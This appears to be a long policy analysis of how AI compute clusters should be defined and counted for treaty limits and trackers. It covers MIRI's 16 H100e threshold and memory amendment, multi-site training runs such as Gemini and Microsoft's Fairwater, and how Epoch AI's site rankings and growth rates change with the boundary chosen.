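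The draft's measure, speed multiplied by the number of bits, avoids the problem of number formats and gives an H100 a score of 15,840. Confusingly, the definition also uses 15,840 for the combined 16-bit speed of 16 H100s, in trillions of operations per second. The figures match only because the first is one H100's 16-bit speed multiplied by 16 bits and the second is that same speed multiplied by 16 chips.

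With a limit of 16 H100e, the boundary matters mostly for small groups of chips. The draft's examples include three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. Two of these servers would be exactly at the limit and therefore exempt, but the third brings all 24 chips under the treaty. Whether Abilene counts as one system or eight hardly matters, because every rack there is far above the limit.

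The first condition requires neither a common owner nor a connection between the chips, so it could cover unrelated hardware. If ten research groups in one university building each owned two H100s and had never connected them, the chips would form a covered cluster of 20 H100e under a literal reading. Inspectors might sensibly ignore it, but the university would need to know that in advance. The draft also doesn't specify how close together chips must be to count as co-located.

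The bandwidth condition has the opposite problem, because it adds up all the connections and many slow ones can together exceed the limit. At the upload speed reported for Covenant-72B, 110 Mbit/s, about 230 participants would reach the limit of 25 Gbit/s. The run had at most 20 participants at a time, with a total of 2.2 Gbit/s, so only the third condition would have joined them into one cluster. Each participant had at least eight B200s, or about 20 H100e, and would have been a covered cluster on its own.

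### Why MIRI chose 16, and what it changed in 2026

*Article V* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty describes its limit of 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) as a compromise between safety and enforceability. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. According to the notes to the article, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. The notes describe the difficulty of finding 1,000 chips as unclear, and say the search is likely to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's agency could later lower the limit to, say, eight H100e.

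Private owners could keep their covered clusters, subject to monitoring. A large data centre could stay where it is, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Another option in the notes is to start with sites above 100,000 H100e and work downwards. This would match what intelligence agencies can find, but it would give states more time to hide smaller sites.

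In April 2026, MIRI amended the definition to make it harder to train across many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could secretly collect thousands of GPUs and keep each group below 16 H100e. The third condition would already forbid the groups from training a model together over slow connections. But an inspector who found one group would see only a small, apparently legal set of chips, and the owner could deny any connection to the others.

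The new definition adds a limit on memory. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because a group that can hold a whole copy of the model needs to communicate with other groups only occasionally. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model of around 80 billion parameters, slightly larger than Covenant-72B.

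The change affects some chips much more than others. An A100 has up to 80 GB of memory, as much as an H100, but about a third of the speed. Under the old definition, an evader could put 50 A100s in one place, with 4,000 GB in total. The new limit allows 16. The change doesn't affect B200s, because the computing limit already caps them at six, which together have only about 1,150 GB.

MIRI reports that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many groups of chips. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested sizes, and the full report had not appeared when MIRI announced them. The need for more groups is the more convincing deterrent. A government willing to break such a treaty could probably pay twice as much, but it would have to hide tens of thousands of locations and rely on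 every technician who visited them to keep quiet.

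## What should be tracked when one training run uses several campuses?

MIRI's memory limit targets someone who secretly spreads a training run over thousands of small groups of chips. Large AI companies spread runs over several sites mainly because one site cannot supply enough chips or power. They acknowledge this but disclose very little about where the chips are.

### Runs that took place

The clearest evidence comes from Google. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first generation, on TPUv4 chips in multiple data centres. The chips were grouped into "superpods" of 4,096. Google split the model among the chips within each superpod and used synchronous data parallelism between superpods, the method that tolerates distance best.

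A "data centre" can be a single building, so on this wording alone the run might have stayed on one campus. Google's other statements make that unlikely. According to the trade publication DCD, Google trained Ultra across multiple sites, but trained the earlier PaLM-2 in a single facility. It would not say how many sites it used for Ultra. *multicluster training*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, attributes this description of the run to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud: "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites".

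*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training of Google's next generations of models on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, again in multiple data centres. At Google's published peak of 918 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second per chip, one pod equals about 4,200 H100e. Google's wording is consistent with a run on two pods (8,300 H100e) or twenty (83,000 H100e).

The number of working chips also changed during the run, because hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. The software dropped the affected "slice" of chips within seconds and carried on at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered, rather than stopping for ten minutes or more. Even someone with full access to the logs would have to choose whether to count the peak, the average or the number of chips Google had reserved.

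OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is a weaker case. *GPT 4.5*, also on Lockwood's website, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said OpenAI needed more computing than it could get in one cluster and "had to go to multicluster training". OpenAI wrote only that it had trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", in the plural. Two clusters can be in neighbouring buildings, so neither statement shows that the run used more than one campus. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* nevertheless lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of training in several data centres, while noting that the distances are not public.

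The notes in *multicluster training* also quote an OpenAI paper on power, which describes jobs that fill most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Sharing a grid does not limit the distance much, because one grid serves most of the eastern half of the United States, including Wisconsin and Georgia.

Disclosures in 2026 have added little about leading models. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) repeats the description of the Gemini 2.5 run without giving the number of sites. The year's most specific account is of a much smaller model, the 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions with Decoupled DiLoCo. Douillard adds that the method can combine two generations of TPU in one run and use idle chips wherever they are. When his team deliberately caused failures, whole groups of chips dropped out of training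 and later rejoined.

Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, expects such scattered capacity to supplement the largest clusters, not replace them, because the most tightly coupled training still needs purpose-built facilities. If Miller is right, a list of large sites will stay useful but will miss smaller sites that contribute intermittently.

### Fairwater, a link without a named run

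Microsoft has named its sites but not a model trained across them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025) introduced the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta and said it was connected to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, as part of an "AI superfactory". GeekWire puts the two roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, a little farther than the sites in NVIDIA's test. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Neither Microsoft account identifies a job that ran on both.

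The Wisconsin end of the link was not ready when Microsoft announced it in November 2025. Atlanta had begun operating in October 2025, but in April 2026 ServerNews' *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию самый мощный в мире ИИ*, a Russian trade report, described the Wisconsin site as about to open and the direct connection as still to come. By June, ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reported that the Wisconsin site was running and connected to Georgia. On 23 June, WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) confirmed that Microsoft had finished its first data centre there. Microsoft may well have had working fibre in November 2025, and perhaps some chips in Wisconsin, but anyone who took the announcement literally would have recorded a joint supercomputer about seven months too early.

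Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, told Microsoft's writers that companies need to train across multiple regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Two years earlier, Google had described training Gemini Ultra across several sites. Both accounts can be true if Google's sites were close enough to count as one region, in which case Gemini's training is weaker evidence about long distances than people assume. Alternatively, Russinovich may have been ignoring Google's work.

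The capacity of the link is also unclear. According to *multicluster training*, Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said in 2025 that the company's AI network, the AI WAN, supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. He presumably meant terabits per second, but he did not say whether that was between two sites or across the whole network. For a model of 10^12 parameters, with 16 Tbit to exchange in each direction per step, the difference is large:

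All 400 Tbit/s between Atlanta and Wisconsin: 16 ÷ 400 = 0.04 seconds

1% of it between Atlanta and Wisconsin: 16 ÷ 4 = 4 seconds

The first is negligible in a 5-second step, but the second would nearly double the step's length unless the chips could compute during the transfer. Microsoft also claims its design supports training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Exchanging the gradients of a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 4 seconds even if this pair of sites had the whole 400 Tbit/s to itself.

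Evidence about cables is inconclusive. Microsoft reports 120,000 miles of new or dedicated fibre, but companies usually count every strand separately, and a single 700-mile cable with 170 strands would account for nearly all of that. Some of the fibre is also in old cable that Microsoft bought years ago and repurposed, so a search for new trenches would miss it. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who counts more than $10 billion in Microsoft's deals with fibre companies. That is about 24 times what Epoch AI estimated for its 4,800 km training network, which suggests that Microsoft is serious about training across campuses. But Microsoft's cloud business would need a great deal of fibre anyway.

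### What each definition records

Suppose Microsoft uses every chip at both Fairwater sites for one run. Epoch AI puts Atlanta at 769,000 H100e in four buildings. ServerNews reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s for Wisconsin. If that means at least 200,000 GPUs, Wisconsin has at least 500,000 H100e.

| Definition | How a list shows the run | Largest system listed |
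|---|---|---|
| Single-building | one entry per building, at about 192,000 H100e each in Atlanta | depends on the size of Wisconsin's buildings |
| Campus | one entry for Atlanta and one for Wisconsin | 769,000 H100e, or more if Wisconsin is larger |
| Fixed-distance | the same two entries at any limit below 1,100 km | 769,000 H100e, or more if Wisconsin is larger |
| Functional | one entry | at least 1.27 million H100e |

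The first three definitions list all the chips, but in separate entries, so each entry understates the capacity behind the run. Raising the distance limit would not help much, because a 1,200 km limit would join the Fairwater sites but also every other pair of Microsoft sites across much of the country, even those never used together.

The functional definition gives the right total for as long as the run lasts, which may be only weeks. Google pre-trained the smaller Gemini Pro "in a matter of weeks", and Microsoft promises that linked sites will finish in weeks what used to take months. If Atlanta and Wisconsin trained together for six weeks a year, a list compiled on a random day would have an 88% chance of listing them separately. A list of yearly peaks would show 1.27 million H100e, which would be wrong for the other 46 weeks.

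If a database groups campuses by whether they could share a training run, rather than whether they are sharing one now, its entries will change less often. But it may end up counting Microsoft's whole cloud as one system, because the company says it has already connected older supercomputers and intends to connect Fairwater to other sites under construction.

### One campus, many jobs

Conversely, a single campus can work on many things at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the Atlanta site, at its size in December 2025, could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. Its operator could use that capacity for one enormous run or divide it among dozens of experiments, and the site would look the same from above either way.

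The sites also serve models to customers, so not all of their capacity goes to training. Microsoft built them for "fungibility", meaning it can move chips between jobs as needed. It names OpenAI, its own superintelligence team and its Copilot products among the users, but doesn't say how the capacity is divided. If half of Atlanta were answering Copilot requests, about 385,000 H100e would be left for a joint run with Wisconsin, and a tracker that added up the full capacity of both sites would overstate the size of the run.

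A record of individual batches of chips helps a little. Epoch AI keeps 248 such entries, each listing a chip type, quantity, site and date. Of these, 218 also list an owner and 161 list a user. Where a whole batch has one known user, a tracker can separate that user's capacity from the rest of the campus. But a batch is usually a building's worth of chips or more, and operators reassign chips far more often than they install them.

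### Counting a company's chips

A tracker can avoid site boundaries by counting all the chips a company owns. Epoch AI does this in its chip ownership data, where it estimates who owns which chips over time. The total limits the size of any training run the company could do on its own hardware, however many campuses it used.

Ownership data also includes chips that are missing from every site list. Epoch AI uses recorded chip sales to estimate that its site database misses about half of the world's AI computing capacity. It also uses the ownership data to guess which chips are in a building, assuming that new chips take about three months to go into service.

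However, ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and has rented Colossus 1, but a list by owner would put the two campuses' combined 1.09 million H100e under Amazon and SpaceXAI. A tracker would need the rental contracts to count by user.

The total also leaves out where the chips are, so a company with a million chips on one campus counts the same as one with a million chips spread over 200 places, although the first could start a very large run tomorrow and the second might need years to build the network. This hardly matters for estimating a country's or company's long-term potential, but it does matter for estimating what they could train next month.

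### Counting a project

Companies often announce computing capacity as a named project, such as Stargate, with a budget and several sites. The announcement can show that the sites share a purpose before anything is built. Epoch AI records a project for 17 of the 96 sites it tracks.

But companies can name projects however they like, and they do so for different reasons. "Fairwater" refers to a family of data centres with the same architecture. The AI WAN also connects older supercomputers outside that family, so a tracker that treated Fairwater as one system would leave out machines that might join a run. It would also include any future Fairwater site from the day Microsoft announced it, whether or not the site was connected to the others. A project name is a useful label for a site but too loose to serve as a unit of capacity.

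### Counting the training run

The training run itself is the most direct unit, and its size in total operations does not depend on any boundary. If several sites contribute, their operations simply add up:

total operations = sum over all sites of (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time)

Two recent laws set thresholds using this measure, regardless of how many campuses the developer used. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, and requires the provider of such a model to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

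Both thresholds are low compared with what today's sites can compute. At 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, Atlanta alone would pass the European threshold in about 6 hours and the Californian one in about two and a half days.

Counting operations also covers campuses that work on the same model without needing a fast link between them. A developer can pre-train a model on one campus, then send the finished parameters to another for reinforcement learning. For a model of 10^12 parameters, the transfer takes under three minutes at 100 Gbit/s. The functional definition treats the two campuses as separate because they never train together, but SB 53 requires the developer to add the operations from both stages.

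Some small questions remain about which operations to count, such as whether to include repeated steps. About 4.5% of the steps that Google computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats, which engineers ran while debugging. If a developer executed 1.03 × 10^26 operations with the same share of repeats, excluding them would bring the total to 0.98 × 10^26, just below California's threshold. The choice matters only for companies near a threshold, but they are also the most likely to ask about it.

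The greater limitation is that outsiders have a record of a run only if the developer reports it, since satellite images can't show how many operations the chips performed. At Google, at least, a single program coordinated every chip in the run and collected information about the whole system, so an auditor with access to its logs could reconstruct which sites took part and when. A developer that rents from several cloud companies may have similar logs.

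A run-based record also leaves out a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. That figure covers experiments as well as the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Sora Turbo, and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of those final runs separately. A run-based record also omits chips that serve customers, although their owner could switch them to training.

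| Unit | What it reveals | What the tracker needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | the most a company could ever combine | sales and ownership data | where the chips are, and who rents them |
| Project | plans and shared financing | announcements | whether the sites work together |
| Training run | what one model took to make | the developer's logs or reports | capacity for experiments, serving and future runs |

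### Sites and dated links

It is better to add a second layer to the list of sites than to replace the list with any of these units, because buildings are still what outsiders can see.

The first layer has one entry per site, drawn by a simple rule such as the campus, with its location, capacity, owner and users at each date. The second layer has one entry per link between two sites, with these fields:

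1. The two sites.
2. The dates on which the link started and ended.
3. What the link was: announced, physically in operation, or in use for a joint training run.
4. Its capacity between these two sites.
5. The name of the run, if there was one.
6. The source, and how confident the tracker is.

Epoch AI's current fields cover nearly all of the first layer but none of the second. Epoch AI already labels owners and users as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and the same labels would work for links.

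The third field matters most because headlines can easily turn "connected" into "trains together", as happened with Fairwater. A tracker that records the stages separately can accept Microsoft's statement that a cable exists without accepting that anyone has trained a model over it. A six-week run would then appear as a six-week entry and leave the capacity of both sites unchanged.

The record of a link should also refer to the sites' capacity at the time instead of storing a separate total, because the same cable can join very different amounts of computing as the sites grow. Lee expects Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, about ten times Atlanta's figure in December 2025.

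96 sites make 4,560 possible pairs, but a tracker would enter only the pairs it had evidence for. A missing entry must therefore mean "unknown". If readers took it to mean "no link", they would underestimate cooperation between sites where companies are most secretive.

Gemini fits this scheme badly because Google has disclosed training runs without naming the sites it used. Microsoft has disclosed sites but hasn't identified a run that used them. For Gemini Ultra, a tracker can at best list the run with two or more unnamed Google sites and add the names if they become public. This is still better than omitting the run, because readers learn that some of the Google sites in the tracker have worked as one system.

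### Filling in the record for Fairwater

Public sources can complete most of the first layer:

| Field | Atlanta | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Location | South Fulton County, near Palmetto | Mount Pleasant |
| Operating since | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Chips | about 304,000 GPUs (estimate) | "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s (company claim) |
| Capacity | 769,000 H100e (estimate) | at least 500,000 H100e, if the claim is true |
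| Users | OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams | probably the same |
| Each user's share | unknown | unknown |

The location of the Atlanta site comes from Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) gives the chip count. At about 2.53 H100e per B200, that count comes to almost exactly Epoch AI's 769,000 H100e, so it is very likely Epoch AI's estimate for all four buildings. But the article assigns it to a single hall, which would make that hall four times as dense as it is. A tracker that used the single-building definition and copied this figure would wrongly list the hall as the world's largest building by compute.

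Diesel permits, a usual clue, are also of little use for estimating the size of the Atlanta campus. Microsoft chose a site with very reliable grid power so that it could do without on-site generators for the GPUs.

The second layer is much emptier:

| Date | Entry for Atlanta–Wisconsin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | link announced, with Wisconsin not yet open | confident |
| June 2026 | link in operation | likely |
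| No date | capacity between the two sites | unknown |
| No date | joint training run | unknown |

Microsoft smooths the power demand of its sites, which probably hides the best outside evidence of a joint run. In synchronous training, thousands of chips start and stop computing together, so a site's power demand swings, and two sites on one run should swing in step. These swings can destabilise the grid, so Microsoft reduces them with extra computing work during quiet moments, power limits in the GPUs and on-site energy storage.

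Only Microsoft and its customers can fill in the last two rows. A regulator could ask for both without seeing anything about the models, since a link's capacity and the dates of its use reveal little about how a company trains them.

### Adding up what one company controls

A company can stay below a threshold for single sites by dividing its capacity among several, and distributed training can still let it train one model across them. Transformer reports a related worry that distributed training will make it harder for governments to track who has enough computing power to train leading models.

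A law can address this by adding up all the capacity under common control before comparing it with the threshold. SB 53 already does this for revenue. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. The same rule for computing capacity would treat four subsidiaries with 100,000 H100e each as one company with 400,000.

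Common ownership does not cover rented chips, such as those OpenAI uses at Abilene and Atlanta, so the rule would have to count capacity a company rents as well as what it owns. Oracle and OpenAI would then both report Abilene. Each report should name the site and the other party so that a government adding up the reports does not count the same million H100e twice.

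## How much do the numbers change with the definition?

A company's total compute stays the same however a tracker divides the company's sites into systems, but the size of a single system can change a lot. Amazon's largest system at New Carlisle has 66,000, 818,000 or 1,032,000 H100e, depending on the definition. The size of Google's largest system at Pryor hardly changes.

### Seven sites counted four ways

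The site totals below come from Epoch AI's list of 30 November 2026, except for Pryor (27 November) and Fairwater Wisconsin (July). All figures are estimates in H100e, and an asterisk marks a cell that depends on a further assumption.

| Site | Largest building | Listed site | Everything within 10 km | Documented links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 556,000–738,000* | 1,475,000 | 1,475,000* | 1,475,000* |
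| Abilene | 127,000* | 1,019,000* | 1,019,000* | 1,019,000* |
| New Carlisle | 66,000* | 818,000* | 818,000* | 1,032,000* |
| Prometheus | 87,000* | 770,000* | 980,000* | 770,000* |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 192,000* | 769,000 | 769,000* | 1,215,000* |
| Pryor (North) | 611,000* | 637,000 | 637,000* | 637,000* |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 | 446,000 | 446,000* | 1,215,000* |

Only five of the 28 cells have no asterisk.

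Epoch AI assigns chips to sites, not buildings, so most of the building figures assume that buildings which opened together have equal shares. In Epoch AI's data, the last two buildings at New Carlisle added 132,000 H100e, or 66,000 each, compared with about 43,000 for each of the earlier ones. Fairwater Wisconsin doesn't need this assumption because only one building is operating there, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published. The figure for Colossus 2 is a range because it is unclear which buildings hold the site's latest growth. Building 1 had 556,000 H100e in April, when it was the only one in use. If the growth took place in a third building, the first two still have about 556,000 each. If it took place in the first two, they average 738,000.

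Three of the listed totals include buildings that Epoch AI assumed had opened by the end of November: two at Abilene, two at New Carlisle and eight tents at Prometheus. Without them, the totals would be 764,000 for Abilene, 686,000 for New Carlisle and 536,000 for Prometheus.

The 10 km column includes compute regardless of who owns it, unlike Epoch AI's rule. This matters most at Prometheus, where Epoch AI put Google's neighbouring site at about 210,000 H100e in June 2026 and Amazon and Microsoft are also nearby, so 980,000 is a minimum. The other cells are based on the assumption that no further large AI site is within range, including that Colossus 1 is more than 10 km from Colossus 2. Fairwater Atlanta could become another exception, because Epoch AI saw two more buildings going up on that campus and did not know whether Microsoft would be the tenant.

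The last column adds up sites that a company or reporter has described as connected. Microsoft says its two Fairwater sites are connected, so the column counts them together, at 1,215,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that the Wisconsin site has 446,000 H100e, equivalent to about 176,000 B200s. That is slightly fewer than you would expect from Microsoft's claim of "hundreds of thousands" of GB200s.

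The evidence for New Carlisle is weaker. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, describes Amazon's Project Rainier as one cluster spread over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. He attributes the locations to one unnamed person and does not describe the network between them. The table adds Amazon's campus in Canton, Mississippi, to New Carlisle, but nothing for Pennsylvania. An Amazon engineer's figure gives a rough idea of what is missing. He told Albergotti that the project could reach 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10^21 operations per second. If that is an 8-bit figure:

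1.3 × 10^21 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 657,000 H100e

At the time, Epoch AI's estimates came to 300,000 for New Carlisle and 214,000 for Canton, which leaves about 143,000 for everywhere else.

Albergotti also reports that Anthropic used most of the chips to serve customers. It trained models on some of them in the evening and paused the training during the day, when customers needed more capacity. Even a correct total for the linked sites would therefore overstate the computing capacity available for daytime training.

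### Where the order changes

New Carlisle ranks third among the listed sites but last by building, while Fairwater Wisconsin moves from last to third when ranked by building. Colossus 2 is first in three columns, but the building column has no clear leader. Google's converted warehouse at Pryor, with 611,000 H100e, has more compute than any building at Colossus 2 if the latest growth at Colossus 2 was in a third building. Otherwise, it probably has less than the largest building there.

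The middle of the table is also sensitive to small errors. Prometheus is ahead of Fairwater Atlanta by only 1,000 H100e, too little to rank them reliably. Counting linked sites together moves Fairwater into second place, 19% above Abilene, but even that gap is smaller than the usual error in Epoch AI's power estimates.

The choice of boundary could determine which site is the largest in late 2027. Microsoft's two buildings next to the Abilene campus should have about 1.5 million H100e by November of that year, according to Epoch AI's June projection. Epoch AI lists them separately from the campus, although its rule might allow a combined entry because Crusoe is developing both projects. The combined entry would have about 2.5 million H100e, more than the two expected leaders, Goodnight in Texas and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which should have about 2.3 million each. It would lead for about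 seven weeks, until Meta's Hyperion site opens in January 2028 with a projected 4.25 million.

### Three days in November

On Friday 27 November 2026, New Carlisle ranked first by power on Epoch AI's list, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW, and Prometheus was not in the top five. By Monday, Colossus 2 led with 1,246 MW and Prometheus was fourth with 676 MW.

Prometheus rose in the ranking because the date of a scheduled increase passed. Since at least early October, Epoch AI's page for the site had shown its power rising from 471 to 676 MW on 30 November, when Epoch AI expected two gas power plants to be fully operational and eight more tents to open. Epoch AI did not have to redraw the boundary or change an estimate that weekend. On the Friday, Prometheus had missed fifth place by 2 MW, behind DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia.

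The growth in the Colossus 2 entry is harder to explain. In August, Epoch AI expected no further growth there until February 2027, when Building 3 would take the site from 946 to 1,531 MW. The new figure adds 300 MW, about half of that step, so part of Building 3 may have opened early. Epoch AI may also have found evidence of more chips in the first two buildings. It probably didn't merge Colossus 2 with Colossus 1, because that would have added 340 MW and 276,000 H100e, whereas the entry grew by 300 MW and 363,000 H100e.

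These changes affect how much the definition seems to matter:

| Boundary | Largest by H100e, 27 November | Largest by H100e, 30 November | Largest by power, 27 November | Largest by power, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Pryor or Colossus 2 | Pryor or Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 |
| Listed site | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
| Documented links | Fairwater | Colossus 2 | Project Rainier | Project Rainier |

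On the Friday, the two Fairwater sites together had more computing capacity than Colossus 2 (1,215,000 H100e against 1,112,000), so which system was largest depended on the definition. On the Monday, Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity under both the site and link definitions.

The power result for Project Rainier assumes that Canton needs as much power per H100e as the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. That adds about 284 MW, for a total of 1,321 MW. Rainier's lead over Colossus 2 is 6%, which is much too small to be reliable.

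### Revisions larger than a boundary change

When Epoch AI removed six buildings from Prometheus in April 2026, the site's projected total fell by 17%. Revisions that did not change a site's boundary have been larger.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), an automatic log of changes, records that the figure for Huawei's Wuhu site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November. The site's power figure barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, because Epoch AI had mainly revised its estimate of which chips were inside. A week earlier, the projection for QTS Cedar Rapids had fallen from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e. Epoch AI had tentatively named Meta as the owner and now expected fewer of NVIDIA's newest Rubin chips there. The log records no change in that site's power.

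The log separates "Revisions" from "Buildout progress", but these labels don't reliably show what happened at the site. Buildings 5 and 6 at Abilene appear as a revision on 28 October, although Oracle had announced their delivery in September. The 1 November entry for Buildings 7 and 8 is labelled as progress, but their opening date is only an estimate.

Epoch AI has also changed its history of record holders. In June, it listed Prometheus as taking the record for computing capacity twice, with 490,000 H100e in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. On its page for Prometheus, it now lists 419,000 for both dates, less than New Carlisle had on either date. Epoch AI now thinks the first tents opened later than it had assumed. In August, infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of only four of the first six tents.

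Delays have a similar effect on forecasts. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected four sites to pass 1 GW of total facility power, which is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power: New Carlisle in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Fairwater Atlanta in March and Prometheus in May. On the current figures, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March and Colossus 2 in June, while Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus had not reached it by the end of November.

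### Why the growth rates differ

Three published growth rates seem to disagree about how fast the largest systems are growing:

| What doubled | Doubling time | Growth per year | Boundary | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | 2.5-fold | contiguous campus | 2019 to March 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 7 months | 3.3-fold | Epoch AI's site rule | August 2024 to June 2026 |
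| IT power of the largest data centre | 10 months | 2.3-fold | Epoch AI's site rule | mid-2024 to September 2026 |

The second and third rates come from the same database and use the same boundary. They differ mainly because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If both records always belonged to the same site, the two rates would imply that computing capacity per megawatt doubles about every 23 months:

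1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70 doublings per month

Real sites have also improved, but more slowly. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per MW in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,175 in June 2026. At that pace, the ratio would double in 30 months. The calculation from the two records is less reliable because they often belong to different sites, as they did in autumn 2026.

The nine-month rate from Pilz and colleagues describes a group of leading systems, while Epoch AI's seven-month rate describes only the record holder, and the two periods overlap by only about seven months. The system boundaries also differ, but this probably explains little of the gap. Since August 2024, most of the records have belonged to Colossus 1, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2, and each would almost certainly also count as one system under the campus definition. Prometheus is the obvious exception, but it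 is no longer credited with a record. Faster construction since 2024 is a more likely explanation for the gap.

A boundary can still change a growth rate by that much. Colossus 1 is a useful starting point because all of its chips are in one building. It had 100,000 H100e on 2 September 2024, so the single-building and site definitions agree on the figure. By 30 November 2026, almost 27 months later, they had moved far apart:

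Largest listed site: 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e, doubling every 6.9 months

Largest building: 100,000 to between 611,000 and 738,000 H100e, doubling every 9.3 to 10.3 months

This test is rough because each rate depends on only two data points, but it shows how someone comparing a building trend with a site trend could mistake a difference in definition for a slowdown. The test can't be repeated for linked sites because nobody knows how large they were at the start.

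### Counts, totals and shares

The seven sites in the first table have 53 or 54 operating buildings, depending on whether part of Building 3 at Colossus 2 is open. A tracker could count 53 systems by building, seven by site, or six if it joins the two Fairwater sites. The combined capacity is 5.93 million H100e in every case, but the average system has 112,000 H100e if there are 53 systems and 989,000 if there are six. An average size therefore means little unless the tracker also states how it defines a system.

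If a tracker sets a minimum size, the total can also depend on how it draws the boundary. Listing each building separately and leaving out those below 100 MW of IT power would exclude all of New Carlisle and Prometheus, plus the older building at Pryor, and reduce the total by 27%. Raising the minimum to 105 MW would also exclude Abilene's 103 MW buildings, and the total would be 44% lower. All seven sites are in the United States, so the American total would fall by the full amount.

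Company totals depend more on whether the tracker counts compute by owner or by user than on where it draws the boundary. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, Canton and Colossus 1, which have 1.31 million H100e between them. It is also one of three users of Colossus 2, but its share is not public, so its total from the four sites could be anywhere between 1.31 million and 2.78 million H100e, and no choice of boundary would narrow that range.

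### What the lists leave out

Pilz and colleagues estimated that their 2025 dataset covered 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for its newer database is 46% (90% interval 30–79%) for 3 December 2026. The dates and datasets differ, so the increase does not reflect better detection alone.

Adding sites has raised coverage slowly. The database had 75 sites in early August and 99 by the end of November. In September, Epoch AI put coverage at 44% with 86 sites, only two points below the December figure. Newly added sites tend to be small, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Between 27 and 30 November, the database gained three sites and its total IT power rose from 15.1 to 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 and Prometheus account for 505 MW of that increase, which leaves roughly 100 MW for the new sites and any other changes.

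In Globaia's copy from early September, operating capacity adds up to about 13.9 million H100e. If that was 44% of the total, the world had about 32 million. With an interval as wide as December's, the total could be anywhere from 18 million to 46 million. The chips missing from the list could therefore total 4 million to 32 million H100e, while the choice between a building and a site changes the largest system's capacity by less than 1 million. Covering more of the missing chips would improve an estimate of world capacity far more than refining the boundary.

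This problem probably affects the largest system less, because many of the missing sites are probably small and a gigawatt site with its own substation is hard to overlook. The evidence for comparing countries is weaker, because most of Epoch AI's entries are American even though its minimum size is lower for foreign sites. If the missing sites are disproportionately foreign, the American share of listed capacity is larger than the American share of world capacity.
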